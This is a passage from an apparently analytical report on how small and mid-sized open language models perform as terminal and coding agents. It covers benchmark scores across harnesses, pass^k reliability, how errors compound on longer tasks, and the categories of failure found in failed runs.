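Several mid-sized models have scores only on version 2.0, and these can't be ranked against scores on 2.1. Vals AI ran two models on both versions in the same harness. Mistral Medium 3.5 rose from 30.3% on 2.0 to 39.0% on 2.1, while Laguna XS.2 fell from 28.1% to 25.8%. Mistral's lead therefore grew from about 2 points to about 13, because of some mixture of repaired tasks and chance.

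The table lists Vals AI's results alongside those in *Small coding models on Terminal-Bench 2* (2026), a web comparison whose author credits the benchmark's leaderboard but does not name a harness.

| Model | Parameters (total / active) | Vals AI, Terminus 2, June 2026 | *Small coding models on Terminal-Bench 2*, harness not stated, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27B / 27B | 44.9% | 59.3% |
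| Gemma 4 31B | 31B / 31B | 39.3% | 42.9% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 128B / 128B | 30.3% | – |
| Laguna XS.2 | 33B / 3B | 28.1% | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117B / 5B | 19.1% | 18.7% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119B / 6B | 16.9% | – |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35B / 3B | – | 51.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122B / 10B | – | 49.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B / 27B | – | 41.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35B / 3B | – | 40.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 26B / 4B | – | 34.2% |

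The 59.3% for Qwen3.6-27B is probably Alibaba's own figure. Qwen reports 63.4% for the same model on version 2.1, and the 4.1-point difference almost exactly matches the average agent's gain from the repaired tasks. The model scored 44.9% in an independent test under standard conditions.

Vals AI did not test Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so the model's 51.5% has no comparable check. If its score dropped by as much as the 27B model's did, it would be about 37%. That is only a guess, but planning around 51.5% would be unwise. A third Alibaba model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, shows a similar discrepancy. Wizwand's *Agentic Reasoning on Terminal Bench Core 2.0*, a collection of published results, lists it at 37.5%, 12 points below its score in the April comparison.

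For Alibaba's models, who runs the test can affect the score more than a new model generation does. Qwen3.8-27B scored 9.6 points higher than Qwen3.6-27B in Qwen's tests on version 2.1, while a single model scored 14.6 points higher in Qwen's test than in Vals AI's. The difference between Qwen3.6-27B and gpt-oss-120b clearly comes from the models, because Vals AI tested both in the same harness. Qwen3.6-27B completed more than twice as many tasks with less than a quarter of the parameters.

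### What separates models of similar size?

The biggest improvements have come with new model generations. In the April comparison, Qwen3.5-27B scored 41.6% on version 2.0 and Qwen3.6-27B scored 59.3%. Qwen3.6-27B also beat the previous generation's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has nearly fifteen times as many parameters and scored 52.5%. Qwen released Qwen3.6-27B on April 22, 2026, and Qwen3.8-27B on August 14, so a statement about what "a 27B model" can do goes out of date within months.

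Active parameters seem to matter less, though they do help. Qwen3.5-27B, a dense model, uses about nine times as many parameters per token as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B but scored only 1 point higher. In the Qwen3.6 generation, the dense model led by 8 points, and Gemma 4 31B led the 26B-A4B version by 9. With only 89 tasks, none of these gaps is conclusive, but all favor the dense model.

Models with the same total and active parameter counts can score very differently. Wizwand's *Agentic on Terminal Bench 2.0* lists two Nvidia models with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters: Nemotron-3-Nano, which scored 8.5%, and Nemotron-Cascade-2, which scored 21.1%. The slightly larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 40.5%, while Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super, with 120 billion total and 12 billion active parameters, scored 31%. Some of this spread could come from different test conditions, since Qwen's scores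 vary a lot depending on who runs the test. But the nearly fivefold difference between models of about the same size suggests that training is the main cause.

The clearest evidence that training for agent work matters comes from Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. They have the same architecture and size, and Suvarna and colleagues ran both in the same harness, so the 10-point gap between them on version 2.1 must come from the extra training. Such training can also make up for a large difference in size. Wizwand's *Terminal Capability Evaluation on Terminal-Bench 2.0* gives 20.2% for Nemotron-T-14B and 27.4% for Nemotron-T-32B, which Nvidia's researchers trained specifically for terminal work. Both scored higher than gpt-oss-120b, which scored 18.7%. The 7-point gap between the two Nemotron-T models suggests that size still helps when the training is similar.

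Qwen3.8-27B scores 20 on Artificial Analysis's general index, which combines nine tests, while the median for open models with 4 to 40 billion parameters is 11. A different model from that range would probably perform much worse. Artificial Analysis now suggests considering the newer Qwen4-35B-A3B instead of Qwen3.8-27B.

### Code repair

Alibaba Cloud reports that Qwen3.6-27B solves 77.2% of SWE-bench Verified and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B solves 76.2%. The gap is five problems out of 500, and Bjarnason and colleagues saw bigger differences between repeated runs of a single agent. It is therefore fairer to call the result a tie than to say, as the company does, that the smaller model outperforms the larger one. Matching a model nearly fifteen times as large is still a strong result, unless the newer model's training data included more of the leaked answers.

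Most independent scores for mid-sized models are for older ones, such as the 24% that Bjarnason and colleagues measured for Qwen3-32B. The increase from 24% to 77% can't be credited entirely to better models, because the two teams used different set-ups.

Qwen has since published SWE-bench Pro results for its models, which it ran in Claude Code after correcting the benchmark's faulty tasks. Qwen3.8-27B scored 61.7%, against 53.5% for Qwen3.6-27B. Qwen also lists Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model from early 2026, at 53.4%. That score is not comparable with the other two, because Qwen used the officially reported score, presumably from the uncorrected tasks, instead of rerunning Opus.

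The size of the improvement from one generation to the next also depends on the test. These are Qwen's own results for the two 27B models, all in the Claude Code harness:

| Benchmark | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo-Bench | 36.2 | 42.3 | 6.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro, corrected | 53.5 | 61.7 | 8.2 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 13.3 | 42.2 | 28.9 |
| QwenSWEBench, in-house | 49.3 | 79.0 | 29.7 |

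On QwenSWEBench, Qwen3.8-27B beats Opus 4.6 by 15 points. On NL2Repo-Bench, which tests whether an agent can write a whole repository, Opus leads by 5 points. The QwenSWEBench result deserves the least weight because the company that built the model also built the test. The threefold gain on DeepSWE is stronger evidence and suggests that the newer model is much better at some kinds of software work, even though the improvement barely shows on SWE-bench Pro.

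### How small can a coding agent be?

In *SWE-PreTrain*, Chai (2026) tested how small a model can be and still fix real bugs. Developers usually train language models on a broad collection of text before training them for agent work. Chai instead trained models from scratch using only records of agents at work, mostly coding agents. Each model went through all 1.76 million sessions, or about 63 billion tokens, once.

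The smallest model, with 22.8 million parameters, solved 3 of 91 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and a model with 905 million parameters solved 34. The smallest model's count excludes its embeddings, which convert tokens into numbers. With them, it has 56.3 million parameters, less than 1% of the size of Qwen3.5-9B.

The 91 tasks are easier than the benchmark as a whole, because Chai selected the ones that at least three models from an earlier series, nanochat, had already solved. The larger model solved 34 of them, or 37%, which isn't comparable to Qwen3.6-27B's 77.2%. Chai could grade 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks offline. If the larger model solved none of those outside the 91, its success rate on the 484 would be 7%, though its true rate could be higher.

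Each model had one attempt per task, with up to 100 turns and the same four tools as in training. The smallest model completed three tasks. In one, it fixed a bug in xarray, a Python library for scientific data. When a user merged two datasets, the result shared a dictionary with the first one, so editing the result also altered the first dataset. The fix took the model 25 tool calls. Finding the right file and making the edit is an achievement for a model this small, but it did not have to work out what was wrong, because the bug report included a suggested fix, which was to return a copy of the dictionary.

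Chai took precautions against leaked answers, and none of the benchmark's problem descriptions or original fixes appears in the training records. However, the fixes for 31 of the 484 tasks partly overlap with code changes in those records, so some contamination remains possible.

Model design also affected how many tasks were solved. Chai compared a standard design with an improved one that combined a newer architecture with a set of training changes. Chai chose these changes by measuring how well each candidate predicted the commands and edits in 495 sessions from software projects absent from the training data. At about 905 million parameters, the improved design solved 34 tasks and the standard one 25. At 341 million, the improved design solved 23, almost as many as a standard model more than twice its size. At the smallest size, the improved design solved 3 and the standard one none,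 a difference that could easily be luck.

The experiment shows that a very small model can learn the code repair routine of searching the project, reading a file and making an edit. It is much weaker evidence about system administration. Training only on agent records, most of them about code, probably teaches a model little about the many programs and configuration files on an ordinary server.

### Results by kind and difficulty of task

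Little public data exists on how well these models do at system administration in particular. Neither Qwen nor Suvarna and colleagues report a separate score for it. Qwen3.8-27B's success rate at setting up the shared finance directory might be far higher or lower than its overall score of 58% or 73%.

Task difficulty is better documented. Suvarna and colleagues ran their three models on both TBLite and Terminal-Bench 2.1. TBLite has 40 easy tasks out of 100, while Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 4 out of 89.

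| Model | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 62.3% | 10.5 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 31.5% | 23.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 21.6% | 20.4 |

From TBLite to the harder version 2.1, the small models' scores fell by about twice as many points as GLM-5.2's. Tmax-9B completed three-quarters as many tasks as GLM-5.2 on TBLite, but only half as many on version 2.1. A small model that seems close to a large one on easy tasks can therefore fall far behind on harder ones.

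Large open models have the same problem with harder tasks. GLM-5.2 completes most of the tasks in version 2.1 but very few of those in version 3.0. Frontier models have progressed further, and Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists a top score of 67.2%. The top score in its *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark* is 91.4%, which leaves the leaders little room to pull further ahead. As small and mid-sized models improve, they could therefore narrow the gap on version 2.1 without narrowing it on harder work.

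## Will an agent that succeeds once succeed again, and does it hold up on longer tasks?

A pass@1 score doesn't show whether an agent that completed a task once would succeed at it again, which anyone scheduling the agent to run every night needs to know.

### pass@k and pass^k

Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed, each averaged over tasks. The two are equal when k is 1, but as k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

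To estimate them, researchers run an agent n times on each task and count its successes, c. For one task, the estimates are:

- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero if b is larger than a. For example, if an agent succeeds in 3 of 5 runs, those runs form ten pairs. Both runs succeed in three of the pairs and both fail in one, so the estimate is 30% for pass^2 and 90% for pass@2. Squaring the success rate of 3/5 would give 36% for pass^2, and this method overestimates on average. Zhao (2026) explains in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that counting groups of runs gives an unbiased estimate of pass^k if the runs are independent and n is at least k. The estimate of pass@k is one minus the share of groups in which every run fails.

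An agent with a high success rate can still have a poor pass^k, the probability that k attempts all succeed. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 29 of 32 attempts at the mlflow-register task, but its pass^5 on that task is only 59%.

### Two agents with the same score

Two agents can both have a pass@1 of 50% when one always solves the same half of the tasks and the other has an even chance on every task.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
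|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same half | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Has an even chance on every task | 50% | 97% | 3% |

For the even-chance agent, pass@5 is 1 − 0.5⁵ (about 97%) and pass^5 is 0.5⁵ (about 3%). An owner can learn which jobs the other agent always completes and let it do those unsupervised. The even-chance agent can't safely be left unsupervised on any job, although retries would make it very capable if something could identify the successful attempts.

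Raising pass@1 to the power k gives the correct pass^k only if every task has the same success rate. When tasks differ in difficulty, the true pass^k is higher because the agent keeps succeeding on the easy ones. The formula gives 3% for both agents, which is too low for the one that always solves the same half of the tasks. For two attempts, the exact relation is pass^2 = (pass@1)² + V, where V is the variance in true success rate between tasks. V is 0.25 for the agent that always solves the same half, so its pass^2 is 0.25 + 0.25, or 50%. V is zero for the agent with an even chance on every task, so its pass^2 is 25%. Treating all tasks as equally hard also overestimates pass@k.

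Real agents fall in between. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a result for GPT-4o on the retail tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The model completed 61% of tasks in a single attempt and 25% in all eight attempts. If every attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, the second figure would be about 2%. (The paper labels the 25% "pass@8" but describes pass^8.) METR, a group that tests AI agents, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on each attempt at the mixed tasks, its pass@5 would be 66% and its pass^5 34%.

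Dividing pass^k by pass@1 gives the chance that, after one success, the next k − 1 attempts at the same task also succeed. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) ran Gemini 3.8 Flash three times on each of 555 customer-record tasks in their benchmark, *CRM-Agent-Bench*. It succeeded in 85.5% of attempts and passed 78.2% of the tasks all three times, so after one success it had a 91% chance of succeeding twice more. Total scores don't show all of this inconsistency. The model passed 480 tasks in the second round and 480 in the third, but 30 tasks had different results in those two rounds.

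A mid-sized model may repeat its successes less often. The ten DeepSWE-preview runs by Bjarnason and colleagues averaged 34.4% and imply a V of about 0.11, which gives a pass^2 of about 23%. After one success, a second attempt at the same bug would therefore succeed about two times in three. This estimate is rough because ten runs don't measure the spread precisely.

### The Princeton reliability study

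Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, measure their four dimensions of reliability with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Test | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five runs of each task under identical conditions | Agreement in outcome, in the choice and order of actions, and in cost |
| Robustness | Five paraphrases of each instruction, tool faults at a rate of 20%, and changed data and tool formats | Accuracy with each change as a share of normal accuracy |
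| Predictability | A request that the agent rate its own confidence after each task | Match between stated confidence and actual success |
| Safety | A language model's review of each run for broken rules | Frequency and severity of violations |

The study used two benchmarks: 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing, file handling and reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. It excluded another 24 airline tasks because of known errors. The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

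Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in a different order. Most models handled injected faults such as timeouts well, but many lost accuracy when the instruction was reworded. An administrator who tests an agent with one phrasing therefore can't assume that a colleague's phrasing will work as well.

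Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed. Running each task only five times inflates the score. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but it would average 0.20 because some tasks would have lopsided results by chance. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier preprint misstated the calculation, so consistency figures quoted from that version may be wrong.

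Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary of the study, attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs vary more. The consistency formula could also explain part of the result. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time on every task scores 0.81 for outcome consistency, while one that succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.04. For choosing a model for unattended work, pass^k is a better measure because consistent failure doesn't raise the score.

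Two agents with equal accuracy can differ in whether they fail on the same tasks each time, as the two 50% agents do. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model capable enough never to fail would be reliable, but point out that current models are far from that.

The study left out open models and terminal tasks, and it used one harness per benchmark. It also set the temperature to zero where the provider allowed it, which could overstate consistency for models that perform best at a higher temperature. Its methods could still be applied unchanged to a local model. An owner could run each job five times, reword it five ways and remove a command such as `setfacl` from some of the machines.

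### Repeated attempts by models running locally

In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested small and mid-sized open models on repeated attempts. The benchmark is built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools such as databases and file stores. They gave 24 models 750 tasks, with three attempts at each. The main score, pass^3, counts a task as solved only if all three attempts pass. Sixteen of the models ran locally on a single data-center graphics processor.

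| Model | Where it ran | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | Hosted | 51.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Local | 48.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Local | 42.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Hosted | 41.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Local | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Local | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Local | 21.1% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Local | 7.2% |

The best mid-sized model scored within sampling error of the best hosted model. The small models did much worse. Qwen3.5-4B scored highest among them, at 27.3%, and beat every model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so size was a poor guide to performance in this group. Thirty-one percent of the tasks were not solved by any model.

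For the strongest models, pass^3 was 7 to 8 points below the single-attempt score. Qwen3.7-Max must therefore have completed about 59% of tasks per attempt. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^3 would have been about 20%, so most of its successes came from tasks it could complete repeatedly.

The test conditions were unusually steady because tools returned recorded results. All three attempts met the same environment, so any difference between them came from the model. However, an agent got an error if it tried an approach that the recording didn't cover. People reviewed runs by the strongest local model, and in 230 of the 461 reviews where the automatic scorer had failed the run, they would have passed it. A single wrongly failed attempt fails the whole task under pass^3, so the true rates are probably higher.

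The results don't transfer directly to a terminal. Each model chose from a short list containing the tools it needed and eight distractors, while a shell offers far more commands. In a separate test, four models had to find their tools in a catalog of 1,168, and accuracy fell by 16 to 23 points. Most tasks also only read data, whereas an administrator's agent makes changes.

Longer tasks were much harder. Averaged over all 24 models, pass^3 was 39% on tasks that needed a chain of one or two tools, 23% on three or four, and 13% on five or more.

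### How errors compound

The simplest explanation for this decline is that every step is another chance to fail. If an agent completes each step correctly with probability s, it completes an n-step task with probability sⁿ. At 98% per step, it completes a 40-step task 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰). At 95%, it does so 13% of the time. Raising per-step reliability from 95% to 98% therefore more than triples the success rate, and completing the task nine times out of ten would require 99.7% per step.

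In this model, an agent is as likely to do a task k times without a failure as to complete one task that is k times as long. Suppose an agent needs eight steps to set up a shared directory and gets each step right 98% of the time. It sets up one directory correctly 85% of the time, but thirty directories need 240 steps, and the chance that they are all correct is less than 1%.

The model assumes that errors are final, that steps are independent and that every step is equally risky. None of these assumptions is quite true. An agent can notice and fix mistakes. If it fixed half of its errors, a 98% success rate per step would effectively become 99%, and the success rate over 40 steps would rise from 45% to 67%. But an agent that misunderstands the request may get many steps wrong for the same reason.

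Tasks also differ in how risky their steps are, which can make an agent seem to grow more dependable as it works. If each step succeeds 99.5% of the time in half of all tasks and 90% of the time in the other half, the average success rate is 42% at 40 steps. Squaring that would predict 17% at 80 steps, but the true figure is 33%, because almost all of the tasks still succeeding at 40 steps are the easy kind. The error rate within each task stays the same throughout. Ord (2026) took a pattern like this in METR's data as evidence that agents make fewer errors as a task goes on. Zhao proves that a mixture of tasks with constant error rates can produce the same curve, so the curve alone can't show whether error rates fall during a task.

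### Does the error rate stay constant?

To test this directly, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B chains of simple arithmetic in which each result fed into the next step. Some chains had 24 steps, and others had the same 24 followed by 24 more. Across 800 runs at each length, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 when the task continued to step 48. The longer task made the same steps harder in all four experiments, including one with gpt-oss-20b, which lost 32 points on its first 48 steps when the chain grew to 96.

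The error rate also rose within a run. If it had stayed constant, the chance of completing 48 steps would be the square of the chance of completing 24. Qwen3-8B's success rate was about 50 percentage points below that. For gpt-oss-20b, the same comparison between 48 and 96 steps showed a shortfall of 13 points. Estimates based on the error rate in the early steps would therefore have made both models look far too reliable on long tasks. The models wrote out these calculations in a single reply, without running commands or reacting to output, so the size of the effect could be quite different at a terminal.

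Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on synthetic tasks with up to 32 steps. In one task that required tool calls, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Llama-3.1-8B always succeeded on chains of two links, but on only 73% of chains of four and 7% of chains of eight. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded on chains of four and succeeded on 87% of chains of eight. If its error rate per link had stayed constant, it would have succeeded on 76% of chains of sixteen, but it succeeded on only 13%. All the published rates are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 attempts at each length, but the gap between 76% and 13% is unlikely to be luck.

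Mittal nevertheless concludes that success mostly follows the compounding formula, because it fitted better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but the best of three simple curves can still be inaccurate. Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered from an error. This fall does not by itself show that new mistakes become more likely as a run goes on. If an early mistake makes all later answers wrong, accuracy per step will drop even when the risk of a new mistake stays the same.

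The two studies seem to disagree about why performance falls on longer tasks. Zhao found that most of Qwen3-8B's decline came from longer lists of numbers in the prompt, while asking for more steps had little effect. In Mittal's tests, shortening the history made performance fall faster with length. Both could be right, since a long input makes it harder to find the right item, but cutting the history can remove something the agent needs. If that holds for terminal agents, compaction would help only when it keeps the details that later commands depend on.

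### Success rates on longer tasks

Khanal and colleagues measured the decline on more realistic work. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, sorted them by how long each would take a person, and ran ten open models three times on each task. The table gives average single-attempt success rates for the small and mid-sized models, with the much larger DeepSeek V3 for comparison.

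| Model | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min | Software tasks over 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (671B) | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% | 74.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 44.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 59.6% | 44.4% | 51.5% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% | 11.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 73.7% | 52.5% | 62.6% | 55.6% | 69.7% |
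| Mistral Nemo (12B) | 53.5% | 12.1% | 12.1% | 8.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 9.1% | 2.0% | 8.1% | 0.5% |

Mistral Small 3.2 looks slightly worse than Qwen3 30B on short tasks, but it succeeds six times as often on software tasks that take a person over half an hour, so a trial on short tasks would have been a bad way to choose between them. These models are older than the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 generations, and the two Qwen3 models ran with their extended reasoning switched off, so newer small and mid-sized models would probably do better. The harness also capped the steps and text per run. Long tasks are more likely to reach those caps, which could account for some of the drop in success on longer tasks.

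The time a person needs for a task is a poor measure of its length for an agent. Khanal and colleagues note that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same duration needs 15 to 25. Their graceful degradation score gives credit for each completed part of a task. From the shortest to the longest tasks, it fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for software but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for documents. An agent that handles long document tasks well may still be unsuitable for long code repairs.

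The paper's main measure, the reliability decay curve, plots pass^k against task length. The published tables give pass@1 instead, so they show how average success declines but not how consistency declines.

Khanal and colleagues also propose a variance amplification factor, which divides the variance in success across long tasks by the variance across short ones. It was about 2.4 to 2.6 for the four strongest models and at most 1.26 for the rest. They read a high value as a sign of capability, but the average success rates largely determine the factor, so it adds little to them. Results vary little when an agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. DeepSeek V3's success rate, for example, fell from 93.3% on shorter tasks to 83.2% on longer ones. Applying the formula p(1 − p) to those rates gives a factor of 2.2, close to the published 2.49.

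Another measure, the meltdown onset point, marks when an agent's choice of tools becomes disorderly, as shown by a jump in entropy over five consecutive tool calls. DeepSeek V3 had the most meltdowns, in 19% of its longest runs, while most of the small and mid-sized models had none. Those models may still have gone off track, because an agent that keeps sending the same command has an entropy of zero and would not register as a meltdown.

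The paper concludes that success falls faster with task length than compounding predicts. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, from which the paper predicts a success rate of 0.758⁴ = 33% on long ones, but the observed rate was 22.2%. This prediction assumes that long tasks are four times as long as short ones. By the paper's own time limits, they are at least six times as long, and 0.758⁶ is 19%, slightly below the observed rate. The conclusion could still be correct, but these numbers don't establish it.

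*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) avoided comparing unrelated tasks by lengthening tasks in controlled stages, adding parts that a correct solution couldn't skip. It tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on web, operating-system, database and simulated-robot tasks. Each extension to an operating-system task typically added one or two permission checks.

As tasks grew longer, success declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply. Web tasks collapsed after a few extensions, while operating-system and database tasks held up for longer. If every step carried the same risk of failure, success would decline smoothly, so the sudden drop fits Zhao's finding that steps become riskier in longer tasks. Wang and colleagues tested no open models, and a small model would probably reach its drop sooner. An agent's record on slightly shorter jobs doesn't predict the drop,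 so an owner who gradually assigns longer jobs should test each new length separately.

### How long a task can an open model handle?

METR summarizes an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the agent is expected to complete half the time. Its tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR measured gpt-oss-120b, a mid-sized model, in August 2025. The only open model it added over the next nine months was Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. There seems to be no comparable estimate for current small and mid-sized models such as Qwen3.8-27B.

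A commenter in the online discussion *how far behind are open models* gives METR's time horizons for Kimi K2 as 58 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. Kimi K2 is far larger than a mid-sized model, but its figures show how quickly the horizon shrinks when an owner needs more reliability. METR assumes that success falls with task length along a logistic curve. Extending the curve through those two points gives a 99% horizon of about 40 seconds. This is only an extrapolation, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

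Small differences in time horizon may mean little for models at this level. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A modest improvement could therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, would require a much larger improvement.

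Requiring repeated success also shortens the horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría (2026), which found that tasks had to be 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter for four runs to all succeed half the time than for a single run to do so. With a constant error rate, they would have to be four times shorter, because four runs of a task would be as hard as one run of a task four times as long. The smaller ratio suggests that risk grows faster than length in METR's tasks too. If the average ratio applied to Kimi K2, its horizon for four successes in a row would be about 25 minutes.

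## What goes wrong during a failed run?

Pass rates don't show how an agent fails, so researchers read the trajectories of failed runs and label what went wrong in each. Several studies use the categories that Merrill, Shaw and colleagues (2026) published in *Terminal-Bench*, the paper that introduced version 2.0 of the benchmark. According to *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026), Merrill and Shaw's group adapted these categories from an earlier list of failures in teams of agents, dropping or merging those that don't apply to a single agent at a terminal.

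### The failure categories

The nine categories form three classes: execution, coherence and verification. All the examples in the table come from setting up the shared finance directory.

| Class | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Disobeying the specification | The agent changes permissions on other folders, despite an instruction to change nothing else |
| Execution | Repeating steps | It keeps running `setfacl` after "command not found" |
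| Execution | Not knowing when to stop | The directory works, but the agent goes on adjusting it |
| Coherence | Losing context | It tries to create the finance group, which its first command showed to exist |
| Coherence | Drifting to another goal | It starts tidying up unrelated accounts |
| Coherence | Acting against stated reasoning | It writes that outsiders must have no access, then gives everyone access |
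| Verification | Stopping early | It reports success before setting any permissions |
| Verification | Absent or irrelevant verification | It finishes without a check, or checks only the free disk space |
| Verification | Weak verification | It sees `drwxrws---` in a listing and never tests whether one member can edit another's file |

The categories overlap. An agent that sees `drwxrws---` and reports success has both checked its work poorly and stopped early, so the counts depend on whether a run can have several labels or only one.

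An agent can test its work and still fail because the tests are too weak. *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (2026) sorts failed runs into its own categories. In the largest category, which covers 42.2% of failures, the agent typically wrote its own tests, passed them all and submitted work that skipped part of the instruction. In another 29.5%, it tried a few easy cases and missed the harder ones. Only 12.9% of the failed runs ended without any check. A language model sorted the runs, following a procedure that the researchers designed after three of them had each read 20 failed runs.

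### Do small models fail in different ways?

In October 2026, Suvarna and colleagues compared failed TBLite runs by two 9-billion-parameter models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, with failed runs by the much larger GLM-5.2. Repeating steps, disobeying the specification and verifying work poorly were among the most common failures for all three models, but each occurred in a larger share of the small models' failed runs. Not knowing when to stop was about equally common at both sizes. Suvarna and colleagues conclude that small models fail in the same ways as large ones, but more often.

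GPT-5 assigned these labels and could give a run more than one. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* reports that Merrill and colleagues compared their own automatic labels with human ones, but that comparison doesn't show how accurately GPT-5 labels the runs of small models.

The percentages also understate how much more often an owner would encounter these problems with the small model, because they cover only failed runs. On TBLite, Qwen3.5-9B fails in 58% of attempts and GLM-5.2 in 27%. A category equally common in both models' failures would therefore affect about twice as many of Qwen3.5-9B's attempts.

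In *CLI-Universe*, Hua, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a sharper difference. They trained Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model, on 6,000 terminal runs and compared its failures on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with those of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-5.4, another language model, had to choose the single category most responsible for each failure.

| Main cause of failure | Four stronger models | Trained Qwen3-32B |
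|---|---|---|
| Verification | 47–60% | 27% |
| Execution | 16–31% | 44% |
| Repeating steps (part of execution) | 0–7% | 23% |

The two results are compatible. If every model sometimes repeats steps and sometimes checks its work badly, a judge that can assign several labels will find the same categories everywhere, while one that must choose a single label will show which problem usually ends the run. For the stronger models, that problem was usually a bad or missing check, while the trained Qwen3-32B more often got stuck before it had anything to check. But the two studies used different models, tasks and judges, so some of the contrast could come from those differences.

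A failed run that repeats steps may have failed for another reason. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a study of agents that investigate technical incidents, found that Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in more than half of both its successful and its failed runs. Verification failures predicted the outcome much better. Suvarna and colleagues labeled only failed runs, so the high rates of repetition they found don't show how many failures repetition caused.

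Many runs by the weakest models never reach an answer. *WorldBench* (2026), which tests agents in several languages, reports that the strongest models failed mostly through wrong output, while the smallest failed mostly by reaching the step limit. That limit accounted for 43% of EuroLLM-9B's failures. These were not terminal tasks, but the pattern matches the one Hua and colleagues found. Unfinished runs are easier to notice than mistakes in finished jobs, which can go unnoticed for weeks.

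### Three moments in a failed run

The categories describe a whole run and don't show when it went wrong. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces when things went wrong in 1,184 failed runs on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. The runs came from three closed models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) and four open ones (Devstral 2, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder 480B), each in three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then read each failed run in full and settled every label. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 to 0.94 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but both started from the same draft, which could have raised their agreement.

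They marked three moments in each failed run:

- The decisive error is the one that, in hindsight, determined the failure. Its median position was step 7.
- The run then becomes unrecoverable, a point that Zhao and colleagues call lock-in. The median was about step 12.
- The first visible sign is the first output that shows something is wrong. The median was about step 16, among the runs that had such a sign.

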